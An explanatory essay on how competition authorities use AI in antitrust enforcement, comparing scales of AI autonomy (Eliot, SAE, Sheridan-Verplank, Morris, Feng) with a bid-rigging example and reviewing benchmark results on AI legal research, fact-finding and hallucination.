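# Levels of autonomy in AI legal reasoning and the use of AI in antitrust enforcement

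## How competition law is enforced and where AI comes in

Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, stops firms from escaping competition with one another. It forbids cartels, in which rivals secretly agree on prices or divide up customers. It also forbids a firm that dominates a market to abuse that position, for example by charging unfair prices or limiting production. The European Commission traces these two bans to Articles 101 and 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. American antitrust law goes back to the Sherman Act of 1890. A public body reviews mergers separately and can oppose those that would harm competition.

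Competition authorities, the public bodies that enforce these rules, now use artificial intelligence to look for cartels, read documents and monitor prices. In *Antitrust and Artificial Intelligence (AAI)*, the AI researcher Lance Eliot (2020) graded such tools by how much legal reasoning they do on their own, from Level 0 (none) to Level 6 (beyond any human). How much autonomy is acceptable depends on the task. A program that picks out unusual tenders for an official to check can be useful even if it is wrong quite often, but a program that decides who broke the law needs to be much more accurate.

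In the EU, the Commission enforces competition law together with national authorities, which run most of the investigations, according to *EU competition policy*, a paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC. The main US enforcers are the Antitrust Division of the Department of Justice (DOJ), the Federal Trade Commission and the state attorneys general.

The European Commission decides its own cases. If an in-depth investigation confirms its concerns, it sends the firms a statement of objections setting out the charges. The firms may then read the non-confidential part of the file and reply in writing (European Commission, 2020), and they can ask for a hearing. After that, the Commission adopts a decision and sets the fine. For example, it sent objections to Deutsche Bank and Rabobank over a bond-trading cartel in December 2022 and fined Rabobank €26.6 million in November 2023 (European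 Commission, *Cartels cases statistics*). It needed no court's approval for either step, though a firm can appeal to the EU courts afterwards.

The DOJ has to prove its case to a judge or jury. Its policy, which Eliot quotes, is to prosecute price fixing, bid rigging and market allocation as crimes and to bring civil cases over most other violations. The law firm newsletter *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) reports that the DOJ won a jury conviction for bid rigging in the third quarter of 2026, which one of its officials called its fourth criminal trial win in a row. A jury tests the DOJ's evidence before convicting anyone. In Brussels, courts review the decision only afterwards, if at all, so an error by AI software early in a case can survive into the decision unless an official or the investigated firm's lawyers catch it.

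### Six phases and a funnel

Eliot divides enforcement into six phases: detect, assess, investigate, recommend, prosecute and implement. He pictures them as a funnel. An authority constantly watches whole markets, but most suspects drop out for lack of credible evidence and only a few reach prosecution.

Eliot gives no figures for the funnel, but few cases reach the end of it. The Commission adopted 225 antitrust enforcement decisions between May 2004 and August 2024, or about eleven a year for the whole EU, according to EU Reporter's *Commission publishes findings of evaluation of EU antitrust enforcement framework* (2024). Much of the narrowing is deliberate. *Competition law investigations by the European Commission*, by the law firm Ashurst, explains that the Commission may turn down cases after a first look because it has other priorities. *Road map Best Practices*, a flowchart of the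 Commission's procedure, shows further points at which a case can end after the statement of objections.

In a hypothetical case of bid rigging, five road builders in one province agree to take turns winning resurfacing contracts. For each contract they choose a winner, who bids €10 million for work that would cost the province €8.5 million under honest competition, and the other four submit higher bids for show.

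In the detect phase, software reads the province's published tender results and flags those that look odd, for example because the losing bids are unusually close together or the winners rotate. A flag is a lead for a person to follow up. Flagging an honest tender wastes an analyst's afternoon, but if the software misses the rigged ones, the province keeps overpaying by €1.5 million a contract, and later phases can't correct the mistake because they only examine flagged tenders.

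Next, in the assess phase, analysts look for an innocent explanation. For example, all five firms may buy their asphalt from the same plant and so have nearly the same costs. If the analysts wrongly accept that explanation, the cartel continues and now has a closed file in its favour. If they wrongly reject it, a small team may spend months investigating firms that did nothing wrong. Lapenta (2023), in *The future of leniency programmes*, a background note for the OECD, warns that screening errors can lead an authority to spend its limited resources on the wrong targets.

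To investigate, the authority demands information and may carry out a dawn raid, an unannounced inspection of the firms' premises. A mistake at this stage can tie up both the authority and the firms for years, since EU antitrust investigations last five years on average, according to Paul, Weiss' *The European Commission Focuses on Speed and Efficiency* (2025). Courts can also overturn a decision to raid if the evidence is too thin. The EU's General Court struck down part of a Commission decision to inspect the tyre maker Michelin because the Commission lacked sufficiently serious evidence for an earlier period, according to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran. A raid also alerts the cartel, so if inspectors visit the wrong office first, the road builders have time to delete their messages.

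In Eliot's account, which uses American terms, the recommend phase ends in a formal recommendation to open a civil or criminal case. The nearest step at the European Commission is the statement of objections. The DOJ would normally treat this case as criminal because it involves bid rigging, though its policy allows exceptions where the law is unsettled or the facts are truly novel. An official who mistakes a lawful joint bid for a cartel may expose managers to a criminal trial, while the opposite mistake wastes years of work.

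Prosecution comes next, before a court in the US or before the Commission itself in the EU. Frank Easterbrook, an American antitrust scholar whom Eliot quotes, argued in 1984 that wrongly condemning a practice is a worse error than wrongly permitting one. If a court condemns a useful practice, every other firm has to drop it too and the benefit may be lost permanently, whereas the harm from a wrongly permitted practice shrinks over time. The argument is strong for conduct that might be useful, such as two small builders bidding together for a job neither could do alone. It is much weaker for the five road builders, because their sham bids benefit only themselves.

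In the last phase, implementation, the authority checks that the firms comply and acts again if they do not. If it misses a relapse, the province pays the inflated price again while believing the problem is solved. The authority may also wrongly find a relapse and punish firms that have complied.

Wrongly letting the cartel go does the province about the same harm at every phase, apart from the wasted work. But wrongly continuing the case becomes more harmful in later phases, since it wastes only an afternoon at the start and may take away someone's liberty near the end.

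### Counting the errors

A screen is a statistic or model that marks items as suspicious. Flagging an honest tender is a false positive, and missing a rigged one is a false negative. Precision is the share of flagged tenders that are rigged, and recall is the share of rigged tenders that the screen flags.

Say the province held 1,000 tenders, of which 50 were rigged. The screen flags 80, and 40 of those were rigged. Its precision is 40 out of 80, or 50%, and its recall is 40 out of 50, or 80%. There are 40 false positives and 10 false negatives. A stricter setting would usually raise precision and lower recall, and a looser one would do the opposite.

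Precision also depends on how common cartels are. The screen in the example flags about 4% of honest tenders. In a neighbouring province with only 10 rigged tenders in 1,000, the same screen would find 8 of them and flag some 42 honest ones, so its precision would drop to about 16%. An official who is told only that a tool "catches 80% of cartels" therefore has little idea how many of its flags will be worth following.

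Recall has a deeper problem, because nobody knows how many cartels remain undetected, a point Lapenta makes about cartel statistics in general. An authority can measure recall on old cases with known outcomes, but those include only cartels that have already been caught.

### Why authorities have started searching

Many cartel cases begin when a member confesses. Under a leniency programme, the first member to come forward with evidence gets immunity from fines, and later ones may get a reduction. The offer exploits distrust among members, since any of the five road builders could report the other four and escape the penalty. In a cartel over car starter batteries, the firm with immunity avoided a reported fine of $1.13 billion, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *Strengthening investigative powers signifies a continued appetite for enforcement*.

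Authorities came to rely on these confessions. Lapenta cites a review of the Commission's cartel decisions from 2006 to 2017, which found that all but two of the investigations had started with an immunity applicant. In Spain, 36 of the 86 cartel decisions between 2010 and 2022 were based on leniency applications.

Between 2015 and 2021, the yearly number of leniency applications fell by 65% across the 51 jurisdictions in Lapenta's data, and by 58% in OECD countries. The number has since partly recovered. OECD (2025) counted 383 applications in 2023, the most since 2016, but another OECD publication, *A Decade of OECD Competition Trends, Data and Insights*, records a 20% fall in 2024. Its yearly growth rates, when compounded, put applications in 2024 more than a third below their 2015 level, excluding US applications.

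Nobody has established the cause of the fall. One possible reason is that a firm that confesses may face damages claims from its customers. Another is that when a cartel crosses borders, the firm has to apply in several countries at once. Lapenta thinks no single factor explains the fall. He doubts that there are fewer cartels, since some American and European studies suggest that the undetected share has stayed high and fairly stable for decades. Leniency still works. A&O Shearman report that it led to two of the Commission's three cartel cases in 2025 and all three of the UK's, and the Commission's director for cartels calls the volume of applications "healthy".

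One of Lapenta's explanations, which bears directly on AI, is that when confessions are plentiful, an authority moves its staff onto them and stops looking for cartels itself. Firms notice, and because they are less likely to be discovered, they have less reason to confess. Active searching raises the risk of discovery, so a screen that finds few cartels could still be worthwhile if the road builders believe in it enough to race each other to confess. That effect is plausible, though harder to measure than the number of flags a screen raises.

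Leniency and complaints are reactive methods, since the authority waits for someone to come to it. In the 2021 research agenda *Computational Antitrust*, Schrepel observed that authorities still relied mostly on such methods and argued that they needed computational tools to look for violations themselves. The OECD had recommended in 2019 that countries combine leniency with active detection, such as analysis of public procurement data. Some authorities are also offering money for information. JD Supra's version of the A&O Shearman article reports that the DOJ can now pay whistleblowers up to 30% of a fine and made its first award, of $1 million, in January 2026.

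### The kinds of AI in use

Statistical screens are the oldest and simplest tools. Lapenta distinguishes structural screens, which identify markets where a cartel would be easy to run (few firms, identical products, high barriers to entry), from behavioural screens, which look for signs that a cartel is already operating. A structural screen alone might well flag road surfacing. A behavioural screen might measure how widely the bids in a tender spread around their average. People choose the formula in advance, and anyone can repeat the calculation.

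In machine learning, a program works out its own rule from data. In supervised learning, staff give the program past tenders labelled rigged or honest, and it learns which combinations of features went with rigging. Spain's authority has a tool of this type. In unsupervised learning, the program searches unlabelled data for unusual patterns. Brazil's authority uses this approach on procurement documents. Machine learning can combine many weak signals, but the resulting rule is harder to explain to a judge.

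Large language models (LLMs) are AI systems trained on text that can read, summarise, draft and argue. Austria's authority uses language models to help with evidence in foreign languages (Schrepel, 2025, *Computational Antitrust: Evidence From 25 Antitrust Agencies*). An LLM on its own may answer from what it learned in training, which is risky when the question is about a particular case file. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) reduces that risk by having the system fetch relevant documents first and then answer from them. French officials can use RAG to search their authority's case databases with questions in ordinary language. Singapore has a chatbot for past merger decisions (Groza, *Leveraging Computational Tools in Antitrust Enforcement*).

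AI agents plan and carry out several actions with tools before a person reviews the result. In 2025, Luxembourg's competition authority was developing agents to classify and label documents. Even in a modest task like this, an early mistake may affect later steps before a person can catch it.

In 2020 Eliot objected to treating either AI or antitrust as a single thing, and expected each phase of enforcement to adopt different technologies at a different pace. So far he looks right, since screens and machine learning are used mostly in the detect phase, where tender data are plentiful, and language models are used mostly in the phases where officials have to read documents.

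### What the authorities say about themselves

Much of what outsiders know about these tools comes from one annual survey by the Stanford Computational Antitrust project, which Schrepel founded. The project invites its partner authorities to describe their own work and publishes their responses. *The Adoption of Computational Antitrust by Agencies* (Schrepel and Groza, 2023) had 26 contributions, and *Computational Antitrust Within Agencies* (Schrepel and Groza, 2024) had 16. The 2025 edition had 25, and *Computational Antitrust Worldwide* (Schrepel and Ribera Martinez, 2026), published in September, had 30.

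The surveys are good evidence that a tool exists and of what its owner wants it to do. They are a poor guide to how common such tools are, because the respondents change from year to year and include only authorities that chose to reply. All 25 contributors in 2025 said they were already using AI, but this doesn't show whether other authorities were. The project also has an interest in the result, because Schrepel describes its practical mission as making computational antitrust a reality.

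The surveys also include no audits. For example, Pakistan's market intelligence unit had found 162 potential cases and reached "a 92% operational efficiency rate", a figure that Schrepel's analysis repeats without defining. The analysis also omits how many of the 162 cases turned out to be real infringements, a number needed to estimate precision.

In the 2026 edition, some authorities report precision, recall and false-positive rates, which earlier editions almost never contained, though the authorities are still assessing their own tools. The Stanford Computational Antitrust Project's *Fifth Computational Antitrust Report, launch conference in Paris* (2026) also reports that language models are now used in case work as well as office tasks, so an error can end up in the evidence against a firm.

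## The seven levels of autonomy and rival scales

*An Ontological AI-and-Law Framework for the Autonomous Levels of AI Legal Reasoning* (Eliot, 2020) set out a seven-level scale for legal work in general, four months before Eliot's antitrust paper. Eliot complained that sellers of legal software could make almost any claim about its autonomy because the field had no agreed way to check, and he wanted buyers, lawyers and researchers to be able to compare products on equal terms. The antitrust paper kept the seven levels and gave each a second label.

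| Level | What it covers | Eliot's examples | Status in 2020 | Label for antitrust work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No automation | People reason by hand, mostly on paper | Paper files, perhaps a calculator or fax machine | In use | None |
| 1: Simple assistance | Everyday software helps the lawyer | Word processing, spreadsheets, online legal documents | Widely in use | Rudimentary (simplistic) |
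| 2: Advanced assistance | More advanced software helps the lawyer | Queries in ordinary language, machine learning that predicts case outcomes | Some in use | Complex (simplistic) |
| 3: Semi-autonomous | Software does some legal reasoning but still assists a lawyer | Knowledge-based systems, machine learning and deep learning for legal analysis | Mostly prototypes and research | Symbolic intermixed |
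| 4: Domain autonomous | A system reasons without human help in a limited legal field | None as yet | None as yet | Domain incisive |
| 5: Fully autonomous | A system does so in every legal field, at a human level | None as yet | None as yet | Holistic incisive |
| 6: Superhuman | A system reasons about law better than any human | None | Indeterminate | Pansophic incisive |

At Level 1, an antitrust tool uses simple formulas, and at Level 2 it uses sophisticated statistics. Level 3 adds symbolic reasoning, in which a program works with explicit concepts and rules, sometimes alongside statistics. The knowledge-based systems in the table work this way, applying rules that experts have written. The label "incisive" is Eliot's word for the fluent, perceptive reasoning he expected from Level 4 upwards, and "pansophic" means all-knowing.

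In December 2020, Eliot placed most research and practical use of AI in antitrust at Level 2. Work at Level 3 was mainly experimental, and Levels 4 and 5 did not exist. He placed lawyers' general use of computers mostly at Level 1. He made this assessment about two years before ChatGPT appeared, so it is now historical. Eliot expected the table's status column to go out of date but the rest to stay the same.

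Eliot kept Level 3, despite his own doubts, because some software does more than ordinary automation but still can't work alone. Some people argue that a system is either autonomous or not, and that a middle category invites misuse.

### What Eliot took from self-driving cars

Eliot adapted his levels from a scale for self-driving cars published by SAE, a standards body for the vehicle industry. The SAE levels run from 0 to 5 and divide the work of driving between a person and a machine. At Level 1 the car controls either its steering or its speed, and the driver does everything else. At Level 2 it controls both while the driver watches the road. At Level 3 the car does all the driving, but a person has to be ready to take over when the car signals. At Level 4 nobody has to be ready to take over as long as the car stays within certain conditions, and at Level 5 the car can drive itself without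 those limits.

SAE calls those conditions the operational design domain. They can include the area, weather, time of day and type of road. For example, a taxi that drives itself only in one city centre and only in dry weather could qualify for Level 4. Without this concept, a car could be rated only as autonomous everywhere or nowhere. Eliot used the concept to define his own Level 4, so a program that handled only bid rigging could reach that level even if it was useless on mergers.

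The idea works less well for law because the boundary of a legal field is often a legal question, while the edge of a city centre can be read off a map. When two small builders bid together, a program made for bid rigging would first have to determine whether this was bid rigging or lawful cooperation. In the US, the same case would also involve criminal law and its rules of evidence. Eliot lists 21 possible legal domains, from admiralty to tax. Antitrust isn't among them, though he says the list is incomplete. He also considers dividing the law by task, such as legal research or contracts.

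Eliot admits that nobody has settled how small a domain may be, and that someone could shrink one until autonomy became trivial. For example, a program that only checks whether bids arrived before the deadline would be autonomous in that domain. He answers that SAE leaves the size of its domains open too, and that people use its levels anyway. That is true, but a buyer should still ask what the domain is before considering the level.

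The SAE scale has no level above full automation. Eliot added one because AI might someday surpass human intelligence and he wanted his scale to be complete. His Levels 4 and 5 are limited to what human lawyers can do. He describes Level 6 as a placeholder that may stay empty, and he doesn't try to define superhuman legal reasoning. A program may beat any person at one narrow task, such as comparing every bid in a country with every other, but be incapable of legal argument. Eliot's scale has no level for such a program because it places superhuman ability above mastery of all law.

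Eliot also left out the most useful part of the SAE scale, its division of labour between person and system. A driver can tell from a car's SAE level whether to keep watching the road, but an official can't tell from the label "semi-autonomous" which parts of a tool's draft to check. Eliot cites a scale for medical robots, also modelled on SAE's, that keeps this division. At its Level 3, the system works out a strategy and a person has to choose or approve it.

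### Problems with the levels

Eliot's lower levels depend on particular techniques, although he argued that a scale should ignore them because they keep changing. Levels 1, 2 and 3 differ largely in the technologies they list, and he treats those examples as a permanent part of the definitions. Machine learning appears at Level 2 when it predicts cases and again at Level 3 when it reasons about them. Levels 4 and above are instead based on how much of the law a system covers and how its ability compares with a person's.

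As a result, an LLM fits at several levels. An official who uses one to search a case file in ordinary language has a Level 2 tool. If the official then asks the same model to argue from the evidence that five road builders rigged their bids, it is doing Level 3 legal analysis. It will also answer questions about divorce, shipping and tax, so it has something like the breadth of Level 5, whether or not its answers are good enough to use unchecked. The antitrust labels don't settle which level an LLM belongs to either, because Eliot expected Level 3 tools to gain explicit symbolic reasoning, whereas LLMs learn to handle legal concepts from large amounts of text.

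The levels also leave out permission, or what an authority allows a system to do. Eliot prefers to grade the general state of the technology. If a law office does a task by hand when software could do it, he would not call that task Level 0. By the same logic, a program that needs two signatures to send a letter gets the same level as an identical program that sends letters by itself. This approach makes sense for a researcher tracking progress, but a firm that receives one of the letters would care a great deal about the signatures. The approach also fits badly with Eliot's wish to help buyers compare individual products.

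Eliot gave no test for passing from one level to the next. He considered listing every technology that belongs at each level, and he suggested that a standards body might one day certify products. In the meantime, he relied on a "reasonableness test", meaning that people should apply the levels in their general spirit. One of his ten criteria for a good scale was that it should be hard to abuse, but the reasonableness test would do little to stop a seller from claiming Level 3 for a Level 2 product.

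*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) sets firmer thresholds. It grades AI systems in general and attaches numbers to each level. To leave the bottom level, for example, a system has to work with at least three tools and succeed at least 60% of the time when conditions shift slightly, among other requirements. The numbers are somewhat arbitrary and have nothing to do with law, but a test can show that a product doesn't meet them.

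### A Turing test for legal reasoning

Eliot (2020), in *Turing Test and the Practice of Law*, tried to fill the gap with a version of Alan Turing's 1950 test. In Turing's version, a questioner exchanges messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to work out which is which. The machine passes if the questioner can't. In Eliot's version, the questions are about law and the hidden person is a legal expert.

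The test doesn't apply at Levels 0 to 2, which have no autonomy. At Level 3 the test is loose, with minimal questions, and a success counts only as "notable". At Level 4 the questioner and the hidden person are both experts in one legal domain, the rules are rigorous, and a pass counts only for that domain. Level 5 needs several experts who together cover all of the law. Level 6 needs the world's best experts, and Eliot concedes that it is unclear how they could design a test for a system more intelligent than they are.

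All this describes who should take part in the test, but Eliot doesn't specify the questions, the pass mark or the number of trials. He calls his grid a "strawman" for others to improve. The number of trials matters a lot. If experts can pick out a machine 80% of the time, it still has a one in five chance of passing a single trial. Over ten trials, the chance that they pick it out five times or fewer is only about 3%. The quality of the questioner matters too, and Eliot notes that one who tosses a coin could let the machine pass.

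The test rewards resemblance to a human, a deeper problem that more trials would not fix. A fluent memo that relies on an invented precedent might well fool the questioner. The questioner would identify a program that compares 10,000 tenders in a second, unless it were deliberately slowed down, a tactic Eliot discusses as "artificial stupidity". The test can't be used on a bid screen that produces only numbers.

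Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) reject the Turing test as a measure of general AI in *Position*, a Google DeepMind paper that proposes a rival scale. They point out that modern language models already pass some versions of the test, and that in practice it often shows how easy people are to fool. For a competition authority, a better test of an AI tool would be a set of old cases with known outcomes. The set would be biased towards cartels that have already been caught, but it would at least show how often the tool was wrong.

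### Who decides and who can say no

The oldest of the rival scales comes from underwater engineering. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how people and computers could share control of remotely operated undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. Their ten levels depend on who chooses an action and who can stop it. Eliot reproduces a later version of the list, which in slightly simpler words runs as follows:

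1. The computer offers no help.
2. It offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows the options down to a few.
4. It suggests one option.
5. It carries out that option if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to object and then acts.
7. It acts and then informs the person.
8. It acts and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts and informs the person only if it decides to.
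10. It decides everything and ignores the person.

For an authority, the step from Level 5 to Level 6 may be the most important on the list. If the official does nothing, the action goes ahead at Level 6 but not at Level 5. At Level 6, inspectors could therefore be sent to a firm because the official was away and did not stop the inspection. Eliot's seven levels would not distinguish between the two arrangements.

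The ten levels are a poor fit for a system that does nearly all of one task and hardly any of another. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore divides the work into four functions and grades each from fully manual to fully automatic: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Averaging the four grades would hide the difference between them if, for example, software collected and scored every tender in the country automatically while people chose whom to inspect and carried out the dawn raids.

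Parasuraman and colleagues also argued that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. A designer should therefore consider the remaining staff's workload, their grasp of the situation, and whether they become complacent or lose their skills. In a cartel unit, an analyst who has stopped reading tenders because a screen does it may no longer notice the screen's errors. The four grades don't measure accuracy, so a fully automatic screen can still perform badly.

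### Separating ability from permission

Several newer scales were written for AI agents. The survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026) sorts them by whether they grade how well the agent performs tasks, what role the agent plays or what role is left for the user.

Morris and colleagues grade ability and autonomy separately. They write about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI at least as capable as a human at most tasks. They grade ability by comparing a system with adults who have the relevant skill. A "competent" system is at least as good as the 50th percentile, an "expert" one reaches the 90th, an "exceptional" one reaches the 99th, and a "superhuman" one outperforms everyone. They also separate narrow systems from general ones. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, is superhuman and narrow, a combination that Eliot's scale can't represent.

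Autonomy has its own scale of six levels: no AI, then AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator, expert and agent. A consultant does substantial work, such as summarising a set of documents, but only when a person asks. An expert leads the work while a person gives feedback or does smaller tasks, and an agent is fully autonomous. Greater ability makes the higher levels possible, but people still choose which level to use. For example, even if cars could drive themselves anywhere, an examiner would want a learner to take the driving test without automation.

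In principle, this is a clear improvement on Eliot's levels. To grade a bid screen, an authority would have to give the same tenders to a group of experienced cartel analysts and count how many of them the screen outperformed. Such comparisons are rare even for general AI. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the Morris scale, finds that existing tests lack robust comparisons with human performance. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) praises the scale for treating autonomy separately but finds the link between percentiles and levels underspecified. Morris and colleagues call their own placement of example systems approximate.

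Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, go further and treat autonomy as the designer's decision. They define it as the extent to which an agent is designed to work without its user. To show that autonomy can vary while ability stays the same, they describe how one agent, with a fixed model and fixed tools, could do the same task at five levels of autonomy. The task is to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

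At Level 1 the user is an operator, who plans the research and asks the agent for a summary or some code. At Level 2 the user is a collaborator, who divides the work with the agent and can take over its part at any time. At Level 3 the agent runs the project and the user is a consultant, who comments on the plan and the sources but may have no way to take over. At Level 4 the user is an approver, who hears from the agent only when it needs a password, gets stuck or needs approval for something consequential. At Level 5 the user is an observer, who can read a log and use an emergency off-switch.

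Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from agency, which is roughly the capacity to act on an intention. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency, but it has a lot of autonomy if it runs all day without supervision. An agent with access to email, court registers and a case database has more agency, even if it stops for advice at every step. An authority would want to know an agent's level of both, since the second agent could do far more damage if it no longer had to stop for advice.

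Researchers disagree about whether more autonomy always means less human control. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) grades agents by how little user input and developer code they need, and argues that people give up control with each step toward autonomy. Morris and colleagues cite the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, who holds that a high degree of automation can coexist with a high degree of human control. Much depends on whether the two sides are talking about the same function. An antitrust authority can automate all its data gathering and still fully control whom it inspects, but it gives up that control if it also automates the choice of whom to inspect.

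Feng and colleagues grade an agent's design, so someone can check and certify it. They propose that an outside body issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its tools and surroundings. A new tool could invalidate the certificate, and the developer would then have to apply again. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for rating the risks of agents that organisations build for themselves, already uses their five levels and requires stricter controls at the higher ones.

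Feng and colleagues also sketch a way to assign a level, which Eliot never did. A tester first runs the agent alone on a set of tasks. If its accuracy reaches a chosen threshold, it is at Level 5. If not, the tester lets a user give approvals, then advice, then more and more help until the agent reaches the threshold, and the amount of help determines the level. The result can contradict the definition behind the test. An agent that is usually wrong, but that its designers allow to run unsupervised, would need a great deal of help to reach the threshold. The test would therefore give it a low level of autonomy, even though nobody supervises it in daily use.

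### One system on five scales

Suppose a competition authority has a system that reads new tenders every night. It flags the bids of the five road builders, drafts a request to inspect their offices and waits for the head of the cartel unit to sign. Once the request is signed, the system sends it to whoever must authorise the inspection.

Changing the system and checking whether its grade changes can show what a scale detects. In the first variation below, the authority replaces the signature with a veto, so the request goes out after 48 hours unless the head of unit objects. In the second, the signature stays but the flags become much less accurate.

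| Scale | Original system | Veto replaces signature | Flags become less accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliot | Level 2 for flagging, arguably Level 3 for drafting | No change | Possibly lower, but there is no threshold |
| Sheridan and Verplank | Level 5 | Level 6 | No change |
| Parasuraman and colleagues | Gathering and analysis high; choice and action partly automatic | Choice and action rise | No change |
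| Morris and colleagues | Autonomy Level 4 (expert); ability unknown without a comparison with analysts | Somewhere between Levels 4 and 5 | Autonomy unchanged, ability lower |
| Feng and colleagues | Level 4 (approver) | Somewhere between Levels 4 and 5 | No change by definition, though their test might give a lower level |

Some of these grades are open to argument. On the scale of Morris and colleagues, the system is an expert because it starts work by itself and leaves one small task to a person. If an official had to start it each time, it would be closer to a consultant, at Level 2. On Eliot's scale, a bold seller might claim Level 4 because the system handles bid rigging without help until the signature, and Eliot's definitions would not clearly rule that out.

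Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the oldest of the five, is the best at identifying the veto, but it does not cover accuracy. Morris and colleagues' scale can account for accuracy if someone compares the system with human analysts. To describe its system honestly, an authority would therefore need at least two grades, one for how good the system is and one for what it may do without a person. The second grade would be better split into separate grades for flagging, drafting and sending, as Parasuraman and colleagues would do, because a mistake in each has different consequences.

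Feng and colleagues' advice also counts against the design. They recommend approver-level agents for work with many low-stakes decisions. For high-stakes expert work, where a lack of human involvement could have legal consequences, they recommend Level 1, with the user in charge throughout. A request to search a company's offices surely belongs in the second group. On that advice, the head of unit should decide what the case is about and have the system look up evidence and suggest wording, instead of receiving a finished request to sign.

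Feng and colleagues give another reason to be wary of the signature. They argue that if a user can release a risky action with a simple approval, an approver-level agent may be about as dangerous as a fully autonomous one. The system would keep the same grade on all five scales whether an official spent two days checking the flagged bids against the file or signed within ten seconds. Feng and colleagues list such "rubber stamping" as an open problem. The authority could learn more from its own records by counting how often the head of unit has sent a draft back and how many of those drafts had real mistakes.

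## How reliably AI reasons about law

A lawyer on the case of the five road builders has to find the statutes and past decisions on bid rigging and work out from the file who agreed to what. The lawyer then has to apply the law to those facts, weigh the builders' defence that they bid independently, and give reasons that a court can check. At the end of 2026, the best AI models are very good at applying a clear rule to facts that someone else has established. They are much less reliable at finding all the relevant law or turning a large file into finished work.

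### Finding the law

In *Legal Research Bench*, Drozdov, Chen and colleagues (2026) at Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, gave 413 open-ended questions about US law to 13 models released between February and June 2026. Fifteen practising lawyers wrote and reviewed the questions. The models could search the web and a database of court opinions, and had up to three hours per question. An answer counted as correct only if its citations were genuine and it met every item on a checklist, which averaged about nine items.

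The best model tested, Claude Opus 4.8, got 42.9% of the questions fully right. It earned about 85% of the available marks, so many of its failed answers were nearly complete. But about 41% of all the models' failed answers missed at least one of the points the lawyers had weighted most heavily. A newer model has since scored 55.3%, according to Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026).

Without search tools, Opus 4.8 dropped to 8.7%, so its accuracy depended mostly on finding and reading the law rather than remembering it. The models also did worse on questions that required them to reconcile several, sometimes conflicting, authorities. On average, they got 20.4% of those questions fully right, compared with 29.9% of the others.

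Before using an LLM to grade all the answers, Drozdov and colleagues compared its marks with those of three lawyers on 341 checklist items. Its marks matched the majority of the lawyers 87% of the time, slightly more often than the lawyers agreed among themselves.

No lawyers took the test, so a score of 43% or 55% doesn't show that a lawyer would do better. Lawyers miss things too, and might also score badly under a rule that one omission fails the whole answer. An earlier Vals AI study did include lawyers, who researched questions in the traditional way. Briefly's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* reports that ChatGPT and three specialised legal products equalled or beat the lawyers on accuracy, and that the four products scored within four points of one another.

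### Establishing the facts

Much legal work starts with a folder of documents, and so does each task in the Legal Agent Benchmark from Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to law firms. *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes 1,250 public tasks from 24 areas of practice. Each task gives an AI agent an instruction of about fifty words and a set of files, some of them irrelevant. In one task, the agent must search a fictional company's contracts for clauses that a takeover would trigger, then write a memo for the team handling the deal. The checklist for that task has 57 items covering nine problems hidden in the files.

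The average task has about 60 items, and the agent fails the task if it misses one. Grupen and colleagues defend this strictness by pointing out that a report that lists only eight of ten risks is incomplete, and that a missing risk could change the price or surface after the deal closes.

Two testing companies run models on 120 further tasks that Harvey keeps private. Gemini 4 Argon came first on the 19 November leaderboard in Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026). It satisfied 96.3% of the checklist items but completed only 27.1% of the tasks.

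Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* adds a test for invented facts. A piece of work gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination, meaning a false statement that would mislead a reader on a point of substance. Astra for Law 6.2, an OpenAI system with its own legal search index, leads with 20.8%. Some models do far worse on this version than on the one without the test.

| Model | Tasks completed (Vals AI) | Tasks completed (Artificial Analysis) | Material hallucinations per task (Artificial Analysis) |
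|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 4 Max | 21.3% | 9.4% | 0.36 |
| Grok 4.7 | 18.3% | 9.4% | 0.74 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 16.3% | 15.0% | 0.06 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 5.0% | 7.2% | 0.75 |

The two companies also use different graders and software, so the hallucination test can't explain every difference. But a checklist of what a good memo should contain may miss something false that the agent has added. Muse Spark 1.3 satisfied 96.0% of the items, the highest rate among the 15 leading entries, but made 1.68 material hallucinations per task. In the road builders' case, a memo could list every suspicious tender correctly and also describe a meeting that never took place.

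### Applying a rule

In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran gave GPT-5 a case that 61 US federal judges had decided in an experiment by Klerman and Spamann. A woman was badly hurt in a car that her friend was driving, and a court valued her pain and suffering at $750,000. The only remaining question was whether to apply the law of Kansas, which capped such damages at $250,000, or that of Nebraska, which had no cap.

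The experiment varied three things, producing eight versions of the case. The first was where the judges sat. Some sat in Wyoming, which has a firm rule that the law of the place of the accident applies. Others sat in South Dakota, which has a looser standard that favours the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. In the experiment, that was supposed to mean the state where both people lived. The second was which of the two states the accident happened in, and the third was whether the materials made the driver or the victim more likeable.

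GPT-5 decided each version 25 times and chose the legally correct state in all 200 runs. The judges did so 52% of the time, which is close to chance. Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 92% and o4-mini 79%. GPT-4.1 scored 50% because it always applied the law of the state where both people lived, which was correct in South Dakota but not in Wyoming.

The judges' result is not as bad as it looks, partly because they had only 50 minutes and no clerks or colleagues to consult. Posner and Saran also doubt that South Dakota's standard required the answer the experimenters marked as correct. The standard lists several factors, including the place of the injury, so a judge who gave more weight to the accident may have been exercising discretion that the law allows.

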